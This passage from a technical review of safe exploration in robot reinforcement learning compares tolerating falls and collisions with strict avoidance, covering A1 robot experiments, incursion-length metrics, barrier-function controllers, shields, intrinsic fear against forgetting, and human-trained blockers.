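SafeExplorer has run only in simulation. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) took almost the opposite approach, working with a real robot and letting it fall. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, they started with gaits that an A1 had learned in simulation and continued the training on a lawn, a carpet, a doormat and a memory-foam mattress. At first, the robot tripped when it paced backwards on the grass and fell when it tried to side-step indoors. After each attempt, a separate policy got it back on its feet before the next attempt.

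This stand-up policy is a recovery policy that acts after a fall rather than before it. The researchers trained it in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a metre at random angles and rewarding it for rolling upright and standing. On the real A1, it worked every time. A fall was therefore unsafe but recoverable, as long as nothing broke. The robot learned to pace steadily in both directions on the lawn in under two hours, and to side-step on each indoor surface in under two and a half. Those times include changing batteries and dealing with malfunctions.

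In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) then dropped the simulated training for walking. Their A1 started with random movements and learned to walk in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, including bark mulch and a hiking trail. They list one earlier experiment that took an hour on the same model of robot, and two that took 1.5 and 2 hours on a simpler robot. Whenever the body tilted more than 30 degrees, the run ended and the stand-up policy from the 2021 work reset the robot.

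After 5 minutes of training on flat ground, the robot could inch forward unsteadily. After 10 minutes it took large steps but couldn't stay balanced, and by 15 it had settled on a more conservative gait that kept it upright. A strict safety rule would have cut short the unstable stage, although the experiment can't show whether the robot needed that stage to learn to balance.

The early falls also revealed a mistake in the reward. The first version rewarded speed in whatever direction the robot's body was facing. A body that points at the ground moves "forward" as it falls, so the robot learned to dive onto its head. Smith and colleagues changed the reward to count only movement parallel to the ground.

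The researchers also took steps to make falls milder and less frequent. They covered the laboratory floor with dense foam tiles and fitted the robot with a protective shell. After early trials, they switched to a lower starting crouch because it led to fewer failures. Although they tolerated falls, they strictly limited how far each joint could move from its starting position, and in simulation the robot made no progress without these limits.

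Neither study gives the number of falls or lists the damage. The 2021 paper mentions malfunctions but doesn't connect them to falls. Without a count of falls, the 3/n rule can't give an upper limit on the failure rate, even if the robots stood up again every time. The videos show that the robots survived training, but how much damage each fall did is unknown.

### Minimising falls or budgeting for them

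Daneshmand and colleagues describe falls as "something to minimize rather than to budget against return". They argue that when a real robot falls, it can break hardware, damage property or injure a bystander. They also tested two algorithms that allow falls up to a set limit, in this case 0.05 per run. Both stayed within the limit on HalfCheetah but exceeded it on Ant and the Go1, by a factor of 19 in the worst case.

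That comparison is weaker evidence against budgets than it appears, because the budgeted algorithms had no recovery policy. On HalfCheetah they averaged 9 and 17 falls, similar to SafeExplorer's 15, but earned less reward. On Ant, one of them matched SafeExplorer's number of falls but earned less than half its reward. To test whether a budget itself does harm, the researchers would have to give both kinds of learner the same recovery policy.

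The A1 experiments suggest that preventing a robot's falls may take longer than letting it fall, if it is sturdy and can stand up by itself. In *A Walk in the Park*, 20 minutes of training produced about 17 minutes of data. Preparing the software took about one of the other three minutes, and standing up, turning around and other interruptions took roughly two, so preventing every fall could have saved at most about two minutes. Rescues also occupied about 13% of the simulated Go1's training steps and 28% of the Ant's, and the real A1 spent most of its balancing practice being rescued.

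The two real-robot approaches are hard to compare. The A1 with a recovery controller improved an already working gait in 45 minutes without falling, while the A1 that was free to fall learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes. The difference in time could come from the learning algorithms or the tasks rather than from whether falls were allowed. SafeExplorer's simulated Go1 is even harder to compare with either, since its 16 million steps would take about 44 hours on a real robot, with a fall about every three minutes.

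The argument that falls do little harm also depends on the robot's size. An A1 whose body drops 25 cm releases about 31 joules. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 90 cm releases about 620 joules, twenty times as much, and could land on someone. Foam tiles and a plastic shell would do much less to make that fall recoverable.

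## A test that separates brief contact from long contact

Counting rescues, as in the SafeExplorer experiments, treats a short rescue and a long one alike. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Boedecker, 2024) finds a similar flaw in total cost, the quantity that a CMDP limits. Eight separate one-step violations have the same total cost as one violation lasting eight steps, although the long one may do much more harm. Eckel and colleagues also argue that brief contact at the boundary of a hazard teaches the learner more than a long stay inside. The boundary shows where the danger begins, and further steps inside may add little.

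### The longest unbroken run

Their metric is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), which measures the longest incursion as a share of the episode:

EMCC = E[ max over the episodes in a rollout of (longest unsafe run / episode length) ]

Here, a *rollout* is a batch of one or more episodes that the learner collects together. Suppose two episodes each last 50 steps and contain 8 unsafe steps, so each has a total cost of 8. In the first, the unsafe steps form a single run, which takes up 8/50, or 0.16, of the episode. In the second, they form runs of 3, 3 and 2, so the longest run takes up only 3/50, or 0.06.

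Eckel and colleagues calculate the metric separately for each third of training to distinguish a learner that makes long incursions only at the start from one that still makes them at the end. Their published figures average the worst 10% of rollouts in each third, so they don't show typical behavior.

The metric counts only the longest run of unsafe steps. A robot that repeatedly spends three steps in the hazard and one step outside it is unsafe for 38 of 50 steps but scores 0.06. Dividing by the episode length also makes tasks with different episode lengths hard to compare, since an 8-step run scores 0.16 in a 50-step episode and 0.008 in a 1,000-step one.

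### A reward inside the hazard

Eckel and colleagues built Circle2D, a simulated task on a flat surface, to test learners quickly. The highest reward lies inside a circular hazard, so a learner that maximizes only reward will head straight into it. Each step in contact with the hazard adds to the cost. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5 per episode.

The task has four levels:

- At level 0, the hazard acts like a wall. The simulator cancels any move into it and charges a cost of 1.
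- Level 1 has the same shape, but the learner can enter the hazard and stay there.
- Levels 2 and 3 cut notches into the hazard. A notch brings the learner closer to the reward without any cost, but it can also trap a learner that keeps looking for small improvements.

The researchers trained five algorithms on Circle2D and on established tasks, each from three random starting points. Some were *on-policy*, meaning they learned only from runs the current policy had just produced. The others were *off-policy* and also reused stored experience from earlier policies.

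The clearest contrast is between off-policy SAC-Lag and on-policy TRPO-Lag. Both maximise reward minus λ times cost. Training raises the weight λ when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below it. This adjustment depends only on the average cost, so it does not respond to how long each incursion lasts. The table shows the results for level 1.

| | Final cost per episode | EMCC, first third | EMCC, second third | EMCC, last third |
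|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 3.32 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| TRPO-Lag | 9.39 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

SAC-Lag had longer incursions than TRPO-Lag throughout training, even though SAC-Lag finished within the cost limit and TRPO-Lag finished at almost twice the limit. In the last third of training, SAC-Lag's worst rollouts still included incursions of about 22 steps, compared with 11 for TRPO-Lag. A limit on average cost allows long incursions if they are rare.

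TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC late in training at levels 1 to 3 because it drove straight through the hazard, so its low score does not make it the safer learner. At levels 2 and 3, its final cost was about 9 and its EMCC about 0.18, which is 9 steps out of 50. Almost all of its unsafe steps therefore seem to have come from a single crossing in each episode. The policy with the best score had learned to break the limit quickly. A quick crossing might do little harm on a hot surface, but if the hazard were a pit, the robot would be lost on every run.

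Across the tasks, the on-policy algorithms mostly had shorter incursions as training went on, with exceptions at level 0 and in PointGoal, a simulated navigation task. The off-policy algorithms showed no clear trend, and some got worse late in training. These patterns are only suggestive because each algorithm had just three runs.

The comparison between the two groups is also uneven, because each rollout's score was the longest run in ten episodes for on-policy algorithms but in a single episode for off-policy ones. Suppose two learners behave identically, spending 20 steps in the hazard in 2% of episodes and none in the rest. With one episode per rollout, 2% of rollouts score 0.40, so the worst 10% average 0.08. With ten episodes per rollout, 18% of rollouts score 0.40, so the worst 10% average 0.40. The on-policy learner's score is therefore five times as bad for the same behaviour. This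 bias works against TRPO-Lag, so it strengthens the finding that SAC-Lag had longer incursions.

More recent work also tracks violations during training, but it averages over many episodes. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated benchmarks, adds up how far a learner exceeds its cost budget throughout training. *CSPO* (2026) measures how many training epochs a learner needs to get back within its limit after exceeding it. An epoch counts as safe if its average cost is within the limit, even if one episode includes a very long incursion. *CSPO* also excludes the first 30% of training from its violation rate, although the learner may be most dangerous then.

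### Long contact and hard contact

EMCC counts longer incursions as worse. That is reasonable when harm builds up over time, as when a motor overheats against an obstacle or a shell scrapes along a wall. It fails for impacts, where the harm depends on force or, as in the drone experiments by Kahn and colleagues, on speed.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how long different kinds of violation last. They examined 22,500 simulated episodes in which robot arms followed written instructions, such as to move a bowl. The arms used already trained policies, so the results concern types of contact rather than exploration. Each control step lasted 0.05 seconds.

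| Violation | Typical longest run, tabletop tasks | Typical longest run, kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | 1 step | 4 steps |
| Another object moved by more than 5 mm | 42 steps | 47 steps |
| Held object tilted by more than 15 degrees | 24 steps | 57 steps |

In the tabletop tasks, a measure that counts consecutive unsafe steps would rate a plate nudged by 6 mm as about 40 times as severe as a typical violation of the force limit. The plate stays where the arm pushed it, so the count depends mainly on when the episode ends. Similarly, a glass knocked over at step 10 of a 50-step episode would score far worse than one knocked over at step 45, although the spill is the same.

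A test that ignores brief contact can also ignore violent contact. When Fan and colleagues counted only force violations that lasted at least two consecutive steps, they found 64% fewer in the tabletop tasks and 30% fewer in the kitchen tasks. Even the fastest wall impacts that Hermeler and colleagues studied might last only one or two steps of this length.

Fan and colleagues instead score how far a violation goes beyond its limit. For contact force, the score is

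severity = min( 1, (force − 200) / 200 )

for any force above 200 N. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 500 N scores the maximum of 1. EMCC would treat all three the same if each lasted one step. But this score has the opposite weakness, because it records only the worst moment and ignores how long the contact lasts. The simulator also smooths out very brief peaks in force, so some of the hardest impacts may look milder than they would be on a real arm.

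A designer could combine the two by giving each step a cost that rises with force and then finding the largest total cost in any unbroken run. A single violent step could then outweigh a long, gentle touch. None of these papers tests such a measure.

### Does brief contact teach more?

Eckel and colleagues do not test their claim about learning. They measure how long each algorithm stays in the hazard, but they don't vary the amount of boundary contact while keeping everything else the same. SAC-Lag and TRPO-Lag differ in much more than their incursions, so comparing them can't show whether short incursions helped learning.

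The *CRAX* results suggest a link between violations and faster learning, but they have the same limitation. The algorithm P3O learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks and had the most cumulative violation on seven of the eight. P3O may have learned faster because it broke the limit more, or its design may have caused both the faster learning and the violations.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a goal at up to 0.5 m/s, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for each collision. In the standard version, the first collision ended the episode and the simulator moved the robot to a new random place. In the other, the robot could continue from where it was until it had collided K times. They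 trained the robot in each version for 50,000 steps from ten random starting points.

With K at 2, the robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than the standard version. Its final success rate was also higher, at 96% versus 93% on the training map and 80% versus 74% on a new one. Any collision counted as a failure in these final tests, so the extra contact in training did not stop the robot from learning to avoid collisions.

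The benefit disappeared when K, the number of collisions that ends an episode, was raised to 50, and the robot did worse than the standard version throughout training. Nothing in the method helps a stuck robot get free, and every step it spends pushing against the obstacle counts as another collision. K therefore also limits how long the robot can stay in contact, which is at most two steps when K is 2. At 50, the robot can fill its memory with nearly identical failures.

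To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues discarded collisions in which the robot's heading had hardly changed since the previous step. With a threshold of 3 degrees and K at 50, this filter removed 94% of the recorded collisions. The choice of K changed the final success rate on the training map by up to 7.2 percentage points without a filter, but by only 1.6 to 3.0 points with filters of various strengths. This supports the idea that the first moments of contact are informative and the later ones mostly repetitive.

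The experiment still doesn't prove that touching the obstacle itself helps. After its first collision, the robot gets another attempt at the difficult spot, whereas the standard version sends it somewhere else. A robot that stopped just short of the obstacle and tried again might learn as much. Real wheeled and legged robots later used the trained policies successfully, but they did not learn from real collisions.

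Learners can also get boundary data from a model of the machine. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter to keep a race car on its track. They calculated trajectories that only just stay within the track edges and added states up to 10 cm to either side. After 30,000 training epochs, a filter trained on these data had a failure rate of 30%, compared with 66% for one trained on points spread evenly along the boundary. With a larger network, the rates were closer, at 45% and 50%. Both filters had boundary data, so the comparison shows which boundary states are most useful but doesn't test whether a learner needs them. It does show that a good enough model can supply such data without a real car leaving the track.

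### When every step in a hazard loses points

EMCC measures the length of an incursion after the fact. A designer can also build duration into the reward by penalizing the learner for every step it spends in a hazard. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) did this because ending the episode at the first collision leaves out what happens afterward. A real robot that hits a tree may stay stuck against it and take more damage.

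The simulated robot drove at 0.2 m/s in a square arena 1.5 m across. It earned 10 points for reaching a goal with a radius of 5 cm and lost 10 points for every step in collision with a round obstacle. Each episode continued until the robot reached the goal or 1,000 steps had passed. The obstacle did not block the robot, but driving straight through its centre took at least 20 steps and so lost at least 200 points, twenty times the reward for reaching the goal.

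Soft actor-critic (SAC), the same standard algorithm that Wang and colleagues used, failed at this task. Its average reward over ten training runs stayed near zero when a safety controller protected it during testing, because it never learned to reach the goal. Without the controller, its average reward was negative, so it hadn't reliably learned to avoid the obstacle either.

Guerrier and colleagues blame the accumulating penalties. Suppose an untrained robot reaches the goal in 5% of episodes and drives through the obstacle in half of them. On average, the goal adds 0.5 points per episode and the obstacle subtracts 100, so the robot has much more to gain from avoiding the obstacle than from looking for the goal. This explanation is untested because they did not train SAC with a single penalty or with episodes that ended on collision. The goal was also small and the robot earned nothing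 for getting closer to it, which would make the task difficult even without an obstacle.

### A barrier function as training wheels

Guerrier and colleagues then added a *control barrier function* (CBF), a number h that is positive when the robot is safely away from the obstacle and falls to zero at the edge of a safety margin. They used

h = ‖x′ − x₀‖² − (δ + ε)²

where x₀ is the centre of the obstacle, δ is a safe distance of 0.45 m, and x′ is a point a small distance ε in front of the robot's centre. Turning doesn't immediately change how far the centre is from the obstacle, but it moves the point in front sideways. With x′ in the formula, a turn affects h at once, so the controller can steer around the obstacle as well as brake.

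The controller has to keep the rate of change of h above a limit:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. If α(h) were equal to h, then h could fall by up to 0.2 per second when it is 0.2, by up to 0.05 per second when it is 0.05, and not at all when it is zero. Among the movements that meet this condition, the controller picks the one closest to the learner's proposed movement, strongly preferring to change the steering rather than the speed. In these experiments, the controller acted only when the robot was already within the safe distance.

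The researchers combined SAC with the barrier function in three ways:

- *CBF Filter* replaces the learner's action with the controller's whenever the robot is too close to the obstacle.
- *CBF Reward* leaves the learner in control but penalises it for departing from the controller's action.
- *CBF Decay* mixes the two actions near the obstacle and gradually reduces the controller's share.

For CBF Decay, the action is

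a = β · a_CBF + (1 − β) · a_RL

where β is the controller's share. It falls steadily to 0 over 5 million training steps. (The paper gives its starting value as 0, but the method works as described only if it starts at 1.) If the controller wants to turn left at 0.6 radians per second and the learner wants to turn right at 0.2, the robot turns left at 0.6 when β is 1, left at 0.2 when β is 0.5, and right at 0.2 when β is 0.

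| Training method | Learned to reach the goal | Learned to avoid the obstacle without help |
|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | No | Not reliably |
| CBF Filter | Yes | No |
| CBF Reward | No | No |
| CBF Decay | Yes | Yes |

The filter removed most of the penalties, so the robot could learn from the reward for reaching the goal. It also removed the experience that would have taught the robot about the obstacle. By the end of training, the learner assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal, and the robot drove through the obstacle once the researchers switched the filter off. Yun and colleagues' drone failed in a similar way when it lost its shield. The robot's failure is a strong example of delayed exposure, and it differs from forgetting a danger because the robot had never learned about the obstacle.

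CBF Decay taught the two parts of the task in order. After about 1 million steps, its value estimates looked almost the same as the filtered robot's and did not reflect the danger of the obstacle. As the controller's influence faded, the robot began to receive penalties and learned to avoid the obstacle. It also learned to drive out of the obstacle and continue to the goal after a collision, without a separate recovery policy. SafeExplorer's growing safe region also allowed more danger as the learner improved, and the timing of the exposure mattered in both cases.

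The failure of CBF Reward is harder to interpret. Guerrier and colleagues suggest that penalties alone may not be enough to teach this task. However, the formula in the paper has no minus sign, so as printed it would reward the robot for ignoring the controller. If the software contained the same mistake, we could learn little about penalties from the result.

Penalties that accumulate don't always prevent learning. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm lost only 0.2 points for each step its tip spent inside a pillar, and it could still reach its goal after passing through. The researchers chose this design because, in early trials where a collision ended the episode, the version without an extra penalty for approaching the pillars ended up colliding in every run.

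The reason may be that the arm lost points at every step for its distance from the goal and for the time taken. If it was likely to lose another 50 points before the episode ended, a collision that deducted 0.2 points and ended the episode would leave it with a higher score. When future rewards are mostly negative, ending the episode therefore acts as a hidden bonus for crashing. This is the reverse of the hidden collision penalty that Honda and colleagues identified, where a car that crashes loses all its future reward.

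Wang and colleagues avoided large accumulated losses in another way. Their robot kept driving after a collision, but the learning algorithm treated each collision as the end of the episode, so the estimated value of the action that caused it included one 10-point penalty and nothing that followed. The robot could therefore practise near obstacles without the estimated loss growing to hundreds of points. But this also hides the difference between brief and long contact, which Guerrier and colleagues wanted the robot to learn.

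Guerrier and colleagues also tested their policies on a real four-wheeled Limo robot, tracked by motion capture. For each method, they chose one of the ten trained policies and ran it without the barrier function from various starting points, with the robot facing the obstacle. The real paths closely matched the simulated ones. The CBF Filter policy reached the goal but drove through the obstacle on the way, while the CBF Decay policy steered around it or recovered after entering it.

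The robot learned entirely in simulation, where 5 million steps represent about 139 hours of driving. The obstacle in the physical test was evidently a marked area rather than a solid object, since the robot could drive through it. The test therefore shows that the learned steering works on a physical robot, but not that the robot could free itself after hitting something solid.

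## Agents that forget the danger they avoid

Guerrier and colleagues' filtered robot never learned to avoid the obstacle, but a learner can also learn to avoid a danger and then forget. Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe learners that repeatedly fail, learn to avoid the failure, and then fail again for as long as they keep training. Forgetting complicates the case for tolerating mild contact as well as the case for strict avoidance, because a learner may not retain what it learned from an early, mild collision.

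### How a learner loses what it knew

Lipton and colleagues studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experience in a *replay buffer* and trains the network on random samples from it. Forgetting happens in four steps:

1. A beginner fails often, so the buffer holds many failures and the network learns low values for the actions that caused them.
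2. The learner avoids those actions, and safe experience gradually replaces the failures in the buffer.
3. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so training on safe states can also change its estimates for dangerous ones. With few failures left in the buffer, nothing corrects this drift.
4. A dangerous action comes to look attractive, and the learner tries it again.

If the buffer holds the last 10,000 steps, it contains about 200 falls when a beginner falls every 50 steps. Once the learner falls only every 100,000 steps on average, the buffer contains no falls about 90% of the time. Keeping all past experience only slows the problem, because failures still make up a shrinking share of the data. A learner with a separate table entry for each state does not forget this way, but tables are impractical for most robots.

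Adventure Seeker is a very simple game built to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by 0.01 plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. The game ends if the player falls off either end. The best policy is to climb until the edge is close and then step back. The DQN soon learned nearly this policy, but later switched to moving right everywhere. It kept alternating between the two, and the rate of falls settled at a constant level. Because rewards rise all the way to the edge, a network with no recent falls to learn from is likely to predict that further right is better.

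### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, gives the learner a second network that only recognises danger:

1. After each catastrophe, the software labels the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that run as safe. The number k is the *fear radius*.
2. A classifier trains on these labels and estimates the probability d(s) that state s is dangerous. Half of each training batch comes from the dangerous states, however rare catastrophes have become.
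3. The software subtracts a penalty from the value that the Q-network learns to predict:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ · d(s′)

Here y is the learning target, and the *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the reward r is 0.9, the discounted future value is 50 and λ is 40. If the classifier rates the danger of the next state at 0.02, the target is 50.1, but at 0.8 it drops to 18.9. Because the penalty applies before the learner reaches the edge, it can discourage a dangerous approach without another fall.

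The fear radius, the number of moves before a failure that count as dangerous, has to be long enough to give the learner warning. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, some classifiers trained with a short radius recognised danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers lengthened the radius to 20 moves, but runs early in training are often shorter than that, so every state in them counts as dangerous. To solve this, the researchers increased the penalty gradually over a million steps.

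With intrinsic fear, every learner stopped falling in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while the better runs with intrinsic fear had a few hundred, even with the shorter radius. A later version of the paper adds three Atari games and counts each lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear increased the reward in all three, but in Seaquest the learner lost lives about as often as without it.

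None of these tasks showed a loss of reward, but the penalty could cause one where the best route passes close to danger. If the classifier gives the states on that route an average danger of ε, the penalty lowers the route's score by at most λε per step, so a learner that optimises the penalised score perfectly loses at most λε of real reward per step. This is a loose bound in Adventure Seeker, where λ is 40 and the reward is at most 1 per step, because an average danger of 2.5% would allow the loss of all reward.

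Intrinsic fear preserves what a learner knows about danger, but the learner still acquires that knowledge only by failing. Each failure in these experiments ended a run or lost the agent a life, so none of them were mild.

### Forgetting and other reasons to repeat a mistake

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested more directly whether forgetting causes repeated mistakes. Their learner played Pong, and they counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. A person blocked every move that would have caused one for about four hours, and then a *blocker*, a network trained on that person's decisions, took over. The learner lost points for each attempt. Once it had mastered the game, the researchers counted how often it still attempted these moves.

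| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses with some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Learner always takes its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued did not reduce the attempts, so random exploration cannot explain most of them. As learning continued, the probability of a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the learner kept forgetting. Their result fits that explanation, but switching off learning stops all drift, including drift unrelated to missing examples.

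Forgetting is mainly a risk for robots that keep learning in use, because a policy can't forget once it stops learning. A fixed policy could still have the problem if an engineer stopped training just after it had drifted.

Some agents repeat mistakes they have not forgotten. In *Assured RL* (2020), an agent with a table of values kept bumping into walls even after assigning those moves a value of minus infinity, because it still chose some actions at random. A version that permanently discarded each harmful action learned the task about as quickly, and its collisions levelled off.

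Lipton and colleagues tried replaying old failures to the DQN more often, but this did not help with forgetting, so missing examples are probably not the only cause. They suggest that the learner also needs a danger zone around each failure.

Later work stores failures mainly to train safety predictors. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with separate buffers for safe and unsafe experience, so that its safety critic would keep training on failures as they became rare. Their method made the robot more robust to pushes and rough ground, but they varied only how far ahead the critic predicted and did not compare separate buffers with a single one. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) also splits its buffer to keep rare failures in the critic's training data.

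Old failures can also distort estimates of risk. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) found that a smaller buffer of recent experience gave better estimates of the probability of failure. That probability depends on what the current policy will do next, so crashes from early in training are weak evidence of how a more skilled policy would handle the same state. Stored failures may therefore be more useful for recognising a hazard than for estimating the current policy's risk.

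Preventing forgetting does not by itself make a learner safe. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested methods under conditions that changed during training. Safe RL methods had lower safety costs but forgot more than methods designed to retain earlier skills. A method that combined both aims had the lowest safety cost in one set of tests but earned less reward.

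### Does avoidance postpone the first encounter?

The argument from delayed exposure consists of three claims: avoidance postpones the first dangerous encounter, the later encounter is worse, and early, mild contact would have prevented it.

A reliable shield postpones contact with unsafe states by design, but a learned safety critic may not. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports quite a few failures early in training, even when the permitted risk was zero, because the critic was still inaccurate. Failures fell quickly after about 500 episodes.

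Saunders and colleagues counted every death on the first level of the game Road Runner as a catastrophe. An early version of their blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. The learner then discovered that it could wait in the top right corner to be killed, repeat the level and collect more points. The blocker did not detect this way of dying, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unprotected learner. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's training data, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20. The late failure happened because dying earned the learner more reward, not because the learner was inexperienced.

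Kahn and colleagues' drone collided only after it began flying faster. This is closer to the usual idea of delayed exposure, but it comes from a single training run.

### Is a later encounter worse?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) comes closest to testing this. Learners trained for 5,000 episodes on six grid tasks with hazards such as obstacles and moving robots. Some had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes, and the researchers then switched it off suddenly or gradually. The violation counts are averages across the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

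| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, the learner broke the rules in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes, compared with 63% of episodes for the learner that never had a shield. Postponing the danger did not make failures more frequent, perhaps because the shielded learner had already found out how to reach the goal. The gradual switch-off nearly eliminated failures. The shield was still blocking some actions during that transition, which helps explain the low count of 27, but the count after learning was also very low. This agrees with the result for CBF Decay, which also withdrew the controller's help gradually.

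A different experiment, in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found a clear disadvantage for protected learners. Learners played a two-player version of Snake and earned a large reward for winning. One way to win was to cut off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. An *informed* shield also penalised the learner for each action it blocked. Each finished policy played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

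| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

Colliding during training helped a lot when the finished policy had no shield, but made almost no difference when it had one. With the strict shield, penalising blocked actions closed about 45% of the gap in unshielded wins, so the learner gained some knowledge of danger without colliding. The researchers suggest that it learned less than it would have from collisions because the shield penalised actions that might lead to a collision several moves later, which made the actual danger harder to identify.

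Neither experiment measured severity. Eckel and colleagues found that some algorithms had longer violations late in training, but they did not compare first encounters that came early in training with those that came late. A trained robot may hit an obstacle harder than a beginner because it moves faster, or recover better because it is more skilled.

### Does early mild contact prevent it?

No published study appears to report the time to first severe contact under both strict avoidance and tolerant exploration, so this claim remains untested. The Snake learners provide related evidence on the value of experience, but their collisions ended the game and were not mild.

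*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* measures when a simulated arm stops colliding with pillars for good. With an extra penalty for approaching the pillars, the arm did so in all 30 runs, at a median of 15,000 training steps. Without the penalty, it did so in 21 of 30 runs, at a median of 120,000 steps. Both versions allowed contact, so the result shows the benefit of penalizing the approach rather than the benefit of touching the pillars.

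*Reinforced Imitation* (2018) allowed a simulated robot several crashes per episode and reports that the extra crash examples made training more efficient. This supports tolerating contact to save training time, but it does not show how tolerance affects later severe crashes. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) also allowed contact with unsafe states early in training. In one task, its shield was off at first, then on in every other episode, and always on after 30 episodes. Because the early contact was unrestricted, this schedule did not test mild contact either.

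A learner can also gain experience near danger without contact. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), a simulated vessel never crashed when it had a safety filter, but without one it crashed in about 40% of episodes during the first 200,000 of a million training steps. The filter also let the vessel experience more unsafe situations in less time, and the researchers suggest this helped it learn from fewer episodes.

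This works only if the protected learner still approaches the danger. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic trained only on data from a very cautious policy. The critic rarely learned what follows riskier actions, such as dragging a bag along a table, although a safety filter has to evaluate those actions. Strict avoidance therefore leaves a larger gap in the learner's knowledge when it keeps the learner far from the boundary than when it stops the learner just short of contact.

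### Learning about danger without touching it

The main reply to the argument for tolerance is that an agent can learn about danger without contact. An ordinary collision cost is 1 in a collision and 0 everywhere else, so an agent may have to hit many obstacles to learn which nearby states are dangerous. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) replaces this cost with an estimate of how often the policy would act unsafely in the surrounding states.

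Their method starts with rules such as "if an obstacle is close in front, do not drive forward". Each rule consists of a set of states and an action to avoid in them. When the robot enters a state that a rule covers, the software does the following:

1. It draws random states from the set, for instance with an obstacle close in front and the goal in any direction.
2. It runs the policy on each of them without moving the robot.
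3. It calculates the share in which the policy would choose the forbidden action, and subtracts this share from the reward.

If the policy would drive forward in 30 of 100 sampled states, the penalty is 0.3. The robot can therefore learn from a single dangerous state about many others that it never has to enter. Checking the whole set exactly took about 157 seconds on average, far too long to repeat during training, while estimating from 100 samples took about 0.05 seconds. The exact check gave an average violation of 76.5%, and the estimate was 76.0%.

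The researchers trained a simulated Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot, to reach goals among obstacles it could pass through. They then tested the best policies in a larger, unfamiliar room.

| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Unsafe choices near obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Ordinary collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Cost budget | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |
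| New penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |

The new penalty reduced the collision cost by 30% and increased the number of goals reached by 20% compared with the ordinary one. The robot with no penalty reached the most goals, but with almost three times the collision cost.

The method still relies partly on contact with unsafe states. The hand-written rules missed some of these states, so after each unsafe contact the software added a rule forbidding the same action in a small area around that state. In a further test with a simulated drone, suitable rules were too difficult to write by hand, so every rule came from an unsafe event. The new penalty still gave the best balance of reward and cost. Its advantage there came from learning more from each unsafe event, so it should need fewer of them, but it still needs some.

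In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) added a probabilistic guarantee on the accuracy of the sampled violation estimate. This does not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. They report fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods on standard benchmarks and in real-world navigation.

People can supply the knowledge too. The blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on a person's decisions prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learner still played well. The labour depends on how often danger comes up:

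time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

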